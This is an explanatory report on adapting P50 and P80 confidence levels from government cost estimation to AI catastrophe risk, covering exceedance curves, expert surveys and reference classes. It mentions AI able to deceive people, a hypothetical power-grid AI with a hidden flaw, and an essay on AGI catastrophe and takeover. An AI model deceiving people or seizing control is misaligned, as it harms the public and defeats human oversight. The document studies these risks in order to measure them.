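# Reporting AI Catastrophe Risk at P50 and P80 Confidence Levels

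## What P50 and P80 mean and how funders use them

A P50 or P80 figure is an estimate with a stated probability of not being exceeded. The final bill for a bridge has a 50% chance of being no more than the P50 cost, and an 80% chance of being no more than the P80 cost, which is higher. Cost estimators call these percentages confidence levels. They report the estimates to the project's funder, usually a government, which uses them to decide how much risk of an overrun to accept and how much money to set aside.

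P50 and P80 figures could in principle describe other uncertain quantities, including the damage from an AI catastrophe (a very large harm caused by AI). Project appraisal is the natural place to start because officials have written rules for using the figures, and builders eventually learn what a project cost. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophe.

A P80 is a single amount that the outcome has an 80% chance of not exceeding. It is often mistaken for a classical confidence interval, which is a range around an estimate, or for a cost plus or minus 20%. Australia's Department of Finance warns against the second reading in *Defining P50 and P80*, and adds that the percentage does not indicate how close the final cost will be to the estimate.

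### The $1,000 project

The department explains the practice through a fictional project with a base estimate of $1,000. An estimator calculates the base estimate by multiplying the quantities of work by the going rates, using the most likely value for each uncertain item and adding no allowance for risk.

The estimator then asks what could change that figure. Some costs are certain to arise but uncertain in size. The department calls these range risks and gives the example of bulk earthworks on a much larger job, where 200,000 cubic metres at $25 each would most likely cost $5.0 million but could cost as little as $4.0 million or as much as $7.0 million. The risk-adjusted estimate uses the average of the possible costs, not the most likely cost. If the estimator assumes a simple triangular distribution over those three numbers, the average is their sum divided by three, about $5.33 million,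 so the risk allowance for earthworks is about $0.33 million. Other costs, such as those of a political dispute or an unexpected problem underground, may never arise. These are contingent risks, and the department weights each by its likelihood, so a 10% chance of a $600,000 problem adds $60,000.

The estimator combines the risks by running a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates the project thousands of times, each time randomly choosing a cost for every range risk and whether each contingent risk occurs, and records the total cost. The estimator then plots the share of runs with totals at or below each amount, which produces an S-shaped cumulative probability curve. The P80, for example, is the dollar figure at which the curve reaches 80%.

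On the department's curve, the base estimate of $1,000 sits at about P15, so a funder who approved exactly that amount would face an overrun about 85% of the time. The base estimate adds up the most likely cost of every item, but that sum is not the most likely total. Costs have more room to rise than to fall (the earthworks could come in $1 million under or $2 million over), and most contingent risks can only add to the total.

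Contingency is the money held above the base estimate to reach the chosen confidence level. The department treats the curve as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the base estimate at P15, so the contingency at any level can be calculated from the standard deviation. P15 is 1.04 standard deviations below the middle of the distribution, and P80 is 0.84 above it. The contingency is therefore 1.04 standard deviations for P50 and 1.88 for P80, which is about 1.8 times as much however wide the distribution is. The amounts below assume an illustrative standard deviation of $100.

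| Confidence level | Budget | Contingency above the base estimate |
|---|---|---|
| P15 | $1,000 | $0 |
| P50 | $1,104 | $104 |
| P80 | $1,188 | $188 |
| P90 | $1,232 | $232 |
| P99 | $1,336 | $336 |
| P99.9 | $1,413 | $413 |

Going from P50 to P80 costs $84 and raises confidence by 30 percentage points. Another $84 adds about 15 points, and the next $84 adds about four. Under the normal curve, confidence approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no finite budget is a P100 budget. The department explains that, in practice, reaching P100 would mean identifying every risk and allowing for it at its full estimated cost, which would make the contingency impractically large. If a project has a small chance of a very large overrun, which a normal curve understates, the last few percentage points cost far more than the table shows.

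### P50 at First Stage, P80 at Second Stage

Funders need the same level from every applicant, or they end up comparing one agency's cautious estimate with another's optimistic one. The Australian government therefore ties the levels to its two-stage approval process for capital works. At First Stage, ministers agree to a project in principle and pay for a detailed business case. At Second Stage, they approve the money to build it. The Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* presents P50 at First Stage and P80 at Second Stage as compulsory. Under the department's current *Capital works and public works*, which covers proposals with a whole-of-life cost of $50 million or more, government entities "must" use P50 in the initial business case, but officials are only "encouraged" to use P80 in the detailed one. The Department of Defence runs its own version of the approval process.

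The P80 at Second Stage comes from a different curve than the First Stage estimate, because between the two approvals the project team investigates the site, settles the design and finds out which risks were real. If these investigations halve the standard deviation of the illustrative project above to $50 and leave the middle of the curve unchanged, the P80 falls from $1,188 to $1,146. The team then needs less contingency for the same level of confidence. The department also wants the scope locked at this point, since a P80 for one railway station is no guide to the cost of a bigger one.

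The department observes that the base estimate usually rises between the stages as the contingency falls. It notes that if the First Stage figures really were P50s, budget estimates should fall for about half of all projects as the work matures. This does not happen, and the department suspects optimism bias (the systematic tendency to forecast lower costs or better results than occur) or a failure to recognise risks.

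### Who supplies the curve and who picks the point

The analyst estimates the probability distribution of a project's cost, and the funder chooses a point on it, such as P50 or P80, based on how much risk to carry. Australia's Department of Finance, in *Cost Estimation*, includes the funder's choice in its definition of contingency, which is the part of the cost that reflects the residual risk "the project proponent is prepared to bear". An analyst who quietly pads the estimate is therefore making the funder's decision. Similarly, a minister who asks for a lower P80 without changing the project is interfering with the analyst's estimate.

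The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) includes an example of a scheme with a base cost of £280,000 and a 12% chance of staying within it. The department has since replaced that edition, according to its *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* web page. The scheme's P50 is £312,000 and its P80 is £348,000, so a funder who chooses P80 over P50 sets aside another £36,000 to cut the chance of an overrun from 50% to 20%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the £36,000 could do and how harmful an overrun would be, which the cost curve doesn't show.

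The example also has an average cost, £320,000, which is higher than the P50. Cost distributions usually have a long tail on the expensive side, and a few very expensive outcomes raise the average without moving the P50. The Department for Transport tells appraisers to use the average when they weigh costs against benefits, and to use the percentiles for budgeting. It suggests that the project might hold contingency up to the average while the organisation above it holds the rest, up to P80. Not every government distinguishes the average from the P50. In its definitions, Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance's *Risk, Time, Cost and Contingency Guidelines* (2025) describes the risk allowance as an "expected" cost and then gives the resulting total a 50% chance of not being exceeded, which can both be true only if the average equals the P50. The difference is often a few per cent for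 construction costs, but it can be nearly all of the average for harms that are usually small and occasionally enormous.

### Other rules

Governments agree much more on the method than on which percentile to use. *Guidance Note 3B* (2023), from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, calls for both a P50 and a P90 for land transport projects that seek federal money. It also calls for a probabilistic estimate whenever the total exceeds $25 million. Below that, the department accepts approximations. In its worked example for a road, the estimator scores six factors, such as scope and site information, and adds up a percentage for each. The total, 35% of the base estimate, is the P90 contingency, and 40% of that contingency is the P50 contingency. The department concedes that only a probabilistic assessment can produce a realistic P-value, and it urges agencies to test the percentages against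 their own completed projects. Still, a reader who sees only "P90" cannot tell whether the budget came from this approximation or a full simulation.

Norway's finance ministry has run a quality assurance scheme for large state projects since 2000. Under the scheme, parliament normally approves a cost frame at about P85, while the agency in charge of the work gets a target of about P50. The responsible ministry controls the difference, so the agency cannot treat this reserve as part of its ordinary budget.

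NASA's *NPR 7120.5F* requires projects with an estimated life-cycle cost above $250 million to calculate a joint confidence level before they move from design to construction. This is the probability of finishing the remaining work both within the budget and by the planned date. The agency plans and budgets at 70% unless the responsible official approves another figure, and anyone who approves less must justify it in writing. To reach a joint 70%, cost and schedule would each need a confidence level of about 84% if they varied independently, because 0.84 times 0.84 is roughly 0.70. Late projects also tend to cost more, so the requirement on each is somewhat lower. NASA listed the rule with an expiry date of 3 August 2026. Less than two weeks before then, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, still treated it as the agency's main project policy in GAO's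 *NASA* (2026). As in Norway, the project manager controls only some of the reserves, and headquarters may hold the rest.

British guidance emphasizes ranges more. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021) calls for an anticipated final cost at the equivalent of P50, with a range around it. It expresses the range as a percentage of that central cost rather than as a pair of percentiles.

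High Speed Two, the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, shows what a cost range leaves out when it has no probabilities attached. In May 2026 the government put the railway's cost at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) reports that the company building the line had divided the programme into 21 projects, estimated each one and tested the combined result against a set of scenarios. The auditors found that the estimates were still highly uncertain. The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026), the summary assessment that accompanied the decision to continue, defended the use of a range but attached no probability to either end. In the *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026), the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, then backed a target of £93.2 billion, deliberately in the lower half of the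 range, to push the company towards efficiency. That may be sensible management, but the target is a little over a third of the way up the range, and without a distribution nobody can work out the chance of meeting it.

The P notation can also confuse newcomers because some industries reverse it. For oil reserves and the output of wind and solar farms, a P90 quantity is one that the field or farm has a 90% chance of matching or exceeding. This makes it a low, cautious estimate, whereas a P90 cost is a high, cautious one. The conventions differ because a lender to a wind farm worries about too little electricity, while a lender to a tunnel project worries about high costs. Harm resembles cost, so a P80 for harm is the amount that the harm has an 80% chance of not exceeding. Anyone who reports a P80 for harm should still state this definition, because a reader from the energy industry could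 otherwise mistake the P90 of a catastrophe for an optimistic case.

### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

P80 figures are accurate only if the estimator is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of many P80 figures from a calibrated estimator, about 80% hold and about 20% do not. The share that held is called the coverage. Calibration is a property of a set of estimates, so a single project can hardly confirm or refute it. A project that overruns its P80 may be one of the expected 20%. Even ten projects are weak evidence. If every P80 were exactly right and the projects were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance that four or more of the ten would overrun. The Department of Finance's remark about budgets that keep rising is an argument about calibration, and it works only because the department has seen many projects.

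Any distribution reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation, is uncertainty about what will happen even when the true probabilities are known. A commuter who has timed the same bus for years may know that it is late one day in five, but not whether it will be late tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, concerns the probabilities themselves or the model that produced them. A visitor new to the route does not know whether the bus is late one day in five or four days in five, but can find out by asking.

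Construction projects face a lot of uncertainty from both chance and lack of knowledge. Next winter's rain is largely chance, but the rock under a tunnel route is already there, and the Infrastructure and Projects Authority uses ground data as its example of an uncertainty that a team can reduce by paying for an investigation. An S-curve combines both kinds of uncertainty, so two projects can have the same P80 for different reasons. A funder can sensibly hold money in reserve for bad weather, but if the ground is poorly understood, it may be better to delay approval and drill. Lack of knowledge, unlike chance, can also make the curve itself wrong. If the estimator's model of the project is wrong, the simulation will repeat the error thousands of times and still produce a smooth, precise-looking P80.

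### What the practice takes for granted

All of this requires a measurable outcome. When a project ends, an auditor can compare its final account with the estimate, although both must be in the same year's prices. For example, the 2026 range for High Speed Two must be converted to 2019 prices, giving £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, before it can be usefully compared with the 2020 estimate. Accountants know how to resolve disputes over such adjustments. But harm from AI could mean deaths, financial losses or the permanent loss of human control, and no final account combines these into one total.

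There also needs to be some reason to believe the distribution is calibrated. Estimators for road and railway projects can use data from completed projects, through methods such as reference class forecasting, which predicts a new case from the results of similar past ones. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority advises against Monte Carlo simulation for novel or complex projects at a very early stage, because the data may be too immature and the method "may provide false certainty". This warning applies even to projects such as unusual tunnels, where engineers can still study other tunnels.

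Finally, there has to be a funder who can act on the difference between two percentiles. With a cost estimate, the funder can hold another £36,000 or accept a greater risk of going over. Contingency works because money can repair the kind of trouble it covers. Guidance for project appraisers treats other kinds of trouble separately. The Department for Transport says that appraisers need not identify catastrophe risk, such as a major war or natural disaster, in the risk assessment, because the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits, already allows for it. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority has teams report "black swan events" separately from the cost estimate, because the whole project would have to be reconsidered even if there were a contingency fund. The worst AI catastrophes would belong with risks like these. If a government learned that its P80 for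 such harm was far above its P50, it could not cover the gap with a reserve. It would have to act on the risk itself, for instance by restricting what developers may build.

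## Deciding what the percentile describes

A project's P80 is a sum of money, but "the P80 of AI risk" could refer to at least four quantities. An analyst could estimate how much harm AI will do in some period and report the P80 of that harm. Alternatively, the analyst could define a catastrophe, treat its probability as unknown, and report the value that this probability is 80% likely not to exceed. An analyst who surveys experts could report either the level that 80% of their answers do not exceed or the P80 of their average answer, which depends on how much the average would change if the survey had included different experts.

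The examples in this table are invented.

| What the P80 describes | Example | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm in a period | $100 billion | The harm has a 20% chance of exceeding $100 billion. |
| Unknown probability of a defined catastrophe | 1% | The analyst is 80% confident that the probability is no higher than 1%. |
| Spread of opinion in a panel | 40% | A fifth of the panel gave a probability above 40%. |
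| Sampling error of a panel's average | 23% | The average view among all experts of this kind is probably no higher than 23%. |

Three of the four examples are probabilities of a catastrophe, so a reader who sees only "P80: 23%" cannot tell which one the analyst means. The difference matters to a funder because a panel can agree closely and still be wrong, and a large panel can disagree widely even when its average hardly changes from one sample to the next.

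METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes 50% and 80% time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it, that a model completes at the stated rate. These percentages are success rates at tasks, not the chance that some harm stays below a limit. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because models succeed more often at short tasks, whereas a P80 cost is never lower than the P50 cost.

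### Zero harm at P50, P80 and P95

Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next five years, and we ignore smaller harms. If we rank 100 equally likely futures from least to most harm, the first 98 contain no catastrophe. The harm is therefore zero at P50, P80, P95 and P98, and appears only above P98. An analyst who copied the project format would correctly calculate a P80 of no deaths and report it.

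*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) includes a toy model in which the loss stays at zero until an AI system crosses a critical threshold and then jumps. The resulting distribution has a block of probability at zero and a long tail of very large losses. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly separates whether an event occurs from how large the loss is if it does. If a catastrophe has probability p, every percentile up to 1 − p is zero. Above that point, the loss at percentile q equals the loss at percentile (q − 1 + p)/p among catastrophes alone. With p at 2%, the P99 is the size of the median catastrophe, since (0.99 − 0.98)/0.02 is 0.5.

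The P80 is also useless for tracking changes in the risk. If a government cut the risk from 2% to 1%, the P80 would stay at zero, as it would if the risk rose to 19%. At 21%, it would jump to the size of a catastrophe. A higher confidence level only lowers the threshold, so a P99 is above zero for a 2% risk but still zero for a 0.5% risk.

Construction estimates have the same feature, but it is rarely noticeable. A 10% chance of a $600,000 underground problem has a P80 of zero on its own. The project's total cost still has an informative P80 because most of the other items will cost something, whereas an estimate for a single catastrophe has no other items.

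### Exceedance curves

The distribution in the example contains all the information a funder needs, but the usual percentiles leave it out. A percentile gives the amount of harm at a fixed probability, while an exceedance curve gives the probability that harm in the period exceeds a fixed amount. The exceedance curve is the estimator's S-curve turned upside down. If the S-curve shows an 80% chance that harm stays within some amount, the exceedance curve shows a 20% chance that harm exceeds it.

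*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls this a risk curve and explains how to draw one. The analyst lists the possible scenarios with the probability and damage of each, sorts them by damage, and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The table below divides the 2% risk among three possible catastrophes, with invented probabilities.

| Deaths in the scenario | Probability of the scenario | Probability of at least that many deaths |
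|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 million | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The last column gives the exceedance curve in steps, showing the full 2% and how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. If the government halved the probability of every scenario, every figure in that column would halve too. The best-known curves of this kind, from a 1975 US study of reactor safety, show how often air crashes, dam failures and other human-caused accidents kill at least a given number of people. Both axes are logarithmic, so common accidents and extremely rare ones fit on the same chart.

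Multiplying each death toll by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 290,000 deaths. Some researchers define risk this way. *CENTRY* (2026), for example, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from an AI system's behaviour. An average at least avoids reporting zero. But Kaplan and Garrick object that it equates a small chance of enormous damage with a large chance of modest damage, and they conclude that "a single number is not a big enough concept" for risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, similarly find that an extremely severe harm can look like a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. The average is also sensitive to errors in small probabilities. In the example, 200,000 of the 290,000 expected deaths come from the scenario with a 0.2% chance, so misjudging that probability by a factor of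 three would badly distort the total.

Exceedance curves do not always rank two options. One policy might mainly prevent catastrophes that kill a million people, while another mainly prevents those that kill 100 million. Their curves could then cross, and Kaplan and Garrick accept that neither risk would simply be larger. The funder has to decide which reduction is worth more.

The curve can also separate different kinds of harm. Kaplan and Garrick tabulate the risk from a train carrying spent nuclear fuel by both the number of people exposed and the dose of radiation they receive. Each cell gives the probability that at least that many people receive at least that dose. An analyst could do the same with deaths and financial losses from AI, without having to decide how many dollars a death is worth.

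The harder problem is specifying the scenarios. *Dark Speculation* points out that the analyst must be able to estimate the losses if the event happened, and gives the example of a biological weapon designed with AI's help. Nobody knows in advance what such a weapon would look like. Critics of the reactor study also objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. To address this, Kaplan and Garrick add a category called "other" and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This works better for nuclear reactors, which change slowly, than for AI, where most of the uneventful years so far involved much weaker systems.

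### Cybercrime losses

Percentiles of harm work when some harm is almost certain and only the amount is in doubt. Victims reported $20.877 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, up 26% in a year, in more than a million complaints, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* explains that cybercrime causes cumulative harm through many separate incidents, whereas AI companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large events. With so many incidents, a year with zero losses is not a realistic possibility.

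The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a panel of AI experts predicted in May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects the losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 (the P50), with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more (the P75). The institute did not publish a P80, but the P50 and P75 imply one of about $100 billion if the logarithm of the losses follows a bell curve. An insurer or bank could use these numbers much as a project funder uses a contingency estimate. The FBI's report on 2031 will show whether losses stayed below them.

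Even here, the analyst has to say what the percentile describes. The $70 billion assumes rapid AI progress, and the median falls to $46 billion if progress is slow. An overall P50 would require a probability for each scenario. The figures also cover all reported cybercrime, with or without AI. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, complaints about AI-related scams accounted for $893 million of the 2025 losses, or about 4%. Even though some victims will not have known that a scammer used AI, the P80 of cybercrime losses is clearly not the P80 of harm from AI.

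### A probability distribution over an unknown frequency

For rarer harms, the analyst may want to put the percentile on the probability instead. Kaplan and Garrick developed a format for this that distinguishes frequency from probability, two words that people often use interchangeably. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin, and can be measured even if nobody has done so. A probability is a degree of confidence based on the available evidence. Someone who has not yet tossed the coin can therefore have a probability distribution over the frequency of heads, with most of the probability near 50% if the coin looks fair.

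To apply this to a catastrophe, the analyst imagines taking the same course of action many times and recording how often at least a given amount of harm follows. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst gives a probability distribution for the unknown frequency. Doing this for every amount of harm turns the single exceedance curve into a family of curves, one for each confidence level. If the P90 curve is at 3% for 1 million deaths, the analyst is 90% confident that no more than 3% of the trials would result in at least 1 million deaths.

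Suppose an analyst is 50% confident that the frequency of catastrophe is 0.2%, 30% confident that it is 1% and 20% confident that it is 8%. The P50 is then 0.2% and the P80 is 1%. The average, weighted by confidence, is 2%, which is also the analyst's probability that a catastrophe will occur. The average is twice the P80 because most of it comes from the 20% chance that the frequency is 8%. A funder has to decide whether to act on the average or on a percentile, but can't compare them if the report gives only "P80: 1%".

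This format shows how much there is to learn. Another analyst might be certain that the frequency is 2%. Both would give the same chance of a catastrophe, but only the first, who is unsure of the frequency, has a reason to pay for research into it.

It also leaves room for manipulation. Gasiola and colleagues note that a regulator could use an upper quantile of a harm's probability to be cautious, or a lower one to avoid unnecessary rules. Someone who relies only on observed frequencies could assign zero probability to any harm not yet seen in the data. A company that classified its own systems this way would have an incentive to collect less data, a tactic Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

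### Frequencies of events that can happen only once

Unlike a coin toss, human extinction can't be repeated, but Kaplan and Garrick say that the trials may be imaginary. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan distinguishes a "one shot" situation, such as a mission to Mars, from one that repeats or that an analyst can imagine repeating. For the one-shot case, he suggests stating a plain probability. A plain probability already expresses the analyst's uncertainty, so it has no P80 of its own. Kaplan and Garrick remark that the question of how confident people are in their state of confidence seems to have no answer.

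If the analyst imagines repeated trials, the percentiles depend on what may vary between trials, even when the analyst's beliefs about the system stay the same. Suppose that an AI system runs a country's power grid and has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. It has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it has the flaw and no chance otherwise, so the overall chance is 2%. If every imagined trial uses this same system, the flaw is present either every time or never, so catastrophes occur in either 20% of trials or none. The analyst is 90% confident that the frequency is zero, so the P50 and P80 are both zero. If developers instead build a new system for each trial, about a tenth of the systems have the flaw and the frequency is 2%, so the P50 and P80 are both 2%.

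A P80 for an unknown frequency therefore needs a description of the imagined trials. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* argues that frequencies can mislead when data are scarce, using the case of a possible rockslide at Åknes in Norway. The argument applies at least as strongly to AI catastrophe, which has no clear set of similar cases.

Kaplan thinks probabilities can still be objective in one sense, because two rational people with exactly the same evidence should assign the same probabilities. People who study AI risk are far from agreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. An analyst could treat the two answers as possible values of an unknown frequency and weight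 each one. But the weights would be the analyst's own judgment, since the group sizes reflect how the organisers recruited participants.

### What an interval around a panel's average covers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts estimated severity only for those they had relevant knowledge of. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

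One of the risks the expert panel assessed was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or develop weapons. The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% if governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. The 95% confidence interval was 16.9% to 26.4%. The researchers calculated this interval by bootstrapping, which involves repeatedly drawing random samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the average changes. The interval therefore describes the sampling error of the average, not the range of the experts' opinions. Nor does it have a 95% chance of containing the true probability of a catastrophe.

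The opinions varied much more than the interval suggests. About 120 experts said they had expertise in this risk. By the usual formula, an interval this wide around an average of 120 answers implies that the answers have a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is more than the average itself. Nobody could answer below zero, so many experts must have given fairly low probabilities while some gave very high ones. The P80 of the panel's average is about 23.5%, but the P80 of the individual answers could be far higher. An analyst would have to calculate it from the data Saeri and colleagues published. If four times as many experts had taken part and disagreed just as much, the interval would have been about half as wide, even though the experts would have known no more about AI.

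The interval also leaves out errors that a larger panel would not fix. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and resampling their answers cannot correct for that. The experts also saw each other's answers before revising their own, so the answers were not fully independent. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies. A funder who read 26.4% as a cautious upper limit on the chance of catastrophe would be mistaking agreement about the experts' average answer for knowledge of the actual risk.

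The survey can also produce a P80 for the severity of harm, because each expert gave a probability for every severity level. Three risks had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between AI developers or countries. The average probability of a catastrophic outcome exceeds 20% for dangerous capabilities and is 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, so the P80 for both falls in the catastrophic level. For competition, the probability is 16.6%, so the P80 falls in a lower level. However, the interval for dangerous capabilities extends below 20%, so a slightly different panel could have lowered its P80 by a whole level.

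### The event, the threshold and the end date

These figures all depend on what counts as the event. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on 40% of similar days or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. Similarly, the chance that one conversation with an AI system causes harm is much lower than the chance that at least one conversation does so during a year. If each conversation had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, a billion conversations would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

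Smaller harms can also count as a catastrophe when added together. Five years of cybercrime at the level reported to the FBI in 2025 would cost about $104 billion, which is more than the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues count as catastrophic. An analyst who counts only single events would not include this total. Saeri and colleagues originally planned a threshold of $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year, so the experts would have been estimating the probability of something that had already happened.

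The number of deaths matters just as much. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The study's average for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the top of that range. Some of the difference arises because the tournaments included generalist forecasters, who tend to give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a better comparison because it asked the same experts about both smaller and larger events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, a threshold that a single accident the size of a plane crash would meet. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was only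 5%, even with rapid AI progress.

The choice of end date can change a probability even when people agree about AI. The institute's experts thought that if the smaller event occurred by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Combined with the 62%, this implies a chance of about 31% by 2035. In the earlier example, AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance over 75 years would be about 26%, and the harm at P80 would rise from zero to at least 1 million deaths.

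## Building the distribution from past cases and causal models

After fixing the event, the threshold and the end date, an analyst still has to estimate the percentiles. Project appraisers do this either by looking at how similar projects turned out or by listing the project's own risks and simulating what might happen. People who study AI risk have tried both methods.

### Reading an uplift from completed projects

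Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, set out the steps of reference class forecasting for the British government.

The planner first chooses a reference class of completed projects. The class has to be broad enough to support statistics, which normally means at least ten projects, but narrow enough that they are comparable with the new one. For each project, the planner compares the final cost with the budget at approval, in constant prices, and then plots the share of projects with overruns at or below each percentage. The planner then decides where the new project belongs on this curve. If it looks like an average member of the class, the planner reads off the overrun that matches the accepted risk and adds it to the budget as an "uplift".

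For roads, Flyvbjerg's uplift is 15% at P50 and 32% at P80. A planner who budgets £100 million for a motorway would therefore ask for £115 million if the funder accepts a 50% chance of an overrun, and £132 million if the funder accepts only a 20% chance.

The uplift depends on which projects are in the reference class. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, recalculated the figures for the Department for Transport using 977 road projects, compared with Flyvbjerg's 172. The P50 uplift changed little, to 16%, but the P80 uplift rose to 47%. For the 202 British roads in the new data, the uplifts are 18% at P50 and 37% at P80. The P80 budget for the same motorway is therefore £132 million on the old data, £147 million on the new international data and £137 million on the new British data. For rail, the P50 uplift fell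 from 40% to 19% when the class grew from 46 projects to 355.

The consultants could at least use the projects' results to choose between classes. They compared bridges with tunnels, found no statistically significant difference in overruns, and pooled them. British roads differed from foreign ones on most of their tests, so they recommended the British class for road costs. They had only 18 British railway projects, too few for a separate class under their minimum of 20.

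An uplift also covers risks that nobody listed, because past overruns include the cost of every problem, such as a landslide, a lawsuit or a buried pipe, whether or not the planners foresaw it.

### The dispute over reference classes

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method. Most of the comparisons favour it, with exceptions. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but regression did better afterwards. A study of Icelandic roads and other transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good. These studies mostly measure how close the forecasts came to the final cost, rather than whether 80% of P80 budgets held.

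The review also covers a long-running argument about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Critics think complexity and honest error explain much of the overrun, and point out that estimators can also be too pessimistic. Another objection is that the method records effects without explaining causes. If a government has already fixed whatever made its past tunnels expensive, an uplift based on those tunnels will be too high.

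Forecasters also have to choose the reference class. A class of all road projects is large but varied. Narrowing it by length or terrain makes the projects more alike but leaves fewer of them. A poor choice can lead to approving bad projects or rejecting good ones. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, reference class forecasting reduced losses by stopping some bad dams, but it also led to the rejection of some worthwhile ones.

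Defenders of the method don't need to win the argument about optimism, because the uplift also corrects for honest error if the next project is likely to go wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Flyvbjerg's guidance says that the method does not try to predict the specific events that will affect a project. Leaving out causes limits what the forecast can explain, but not necessarily its accuracy. The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Oxford Global Projects concede that the method beats the alternatives only when the class is large enough and similar enough to the project, and they recommend combining it with an estimate built up from the project's own risks.

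According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Flyvbjerg has argued that the method helps most with non-routine projects, where planners have the least experience and the most optimism. He means projects that are new to a particular place or organisation, such as a city's first metro, whose planners can learn from other cities' metros. His argument doesn't show that the method suits AI catastrophe, because nobody anywhere has completed a transition to AI that outperforms people at everything.

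### Reference classes for advanced AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes anyway. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the essay concerns a superhuman version. Freitas-Groff collected sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble and measured how often the events in each set ended badly, mostly over a period of 50 years. Each average below gives more weight to the cases Freitas-Groff found more relevant.

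| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% |

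The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. By comparison, the P80 uplifts for British and international roads were 37% and 47%. Estimates within the species class alone range from zero to 67%. Their average drops from 6.7% to 0.5% with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest values.

How an analyst counts cases can matter as much as the choice of class. Threatening inventions have never caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from a prior (a distribution chosen before looking at the record) and updates it with each invention that people survived. Under the chosen prior, the chance of extinction after n such inventions is 0.5/(n + 1). The lowest estimate for this class, 0.61%, corresponds to about 81 inventions, and the highest, 6.33%, to about seven. Grouping the inventions into categories can move the estimate from the lowest to the highest without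 any new evidence about the past. A flat prior, which treats every probability as equally likely, would nearly double both estimates.

After combining the reference classes in various ways, Freitas-Groff estimates a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI will cause extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff also estimates that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. An analyst who counts loss of control as a catastrophe will therefore get a different answer from one who counts only extinction, even with the same reference classes.

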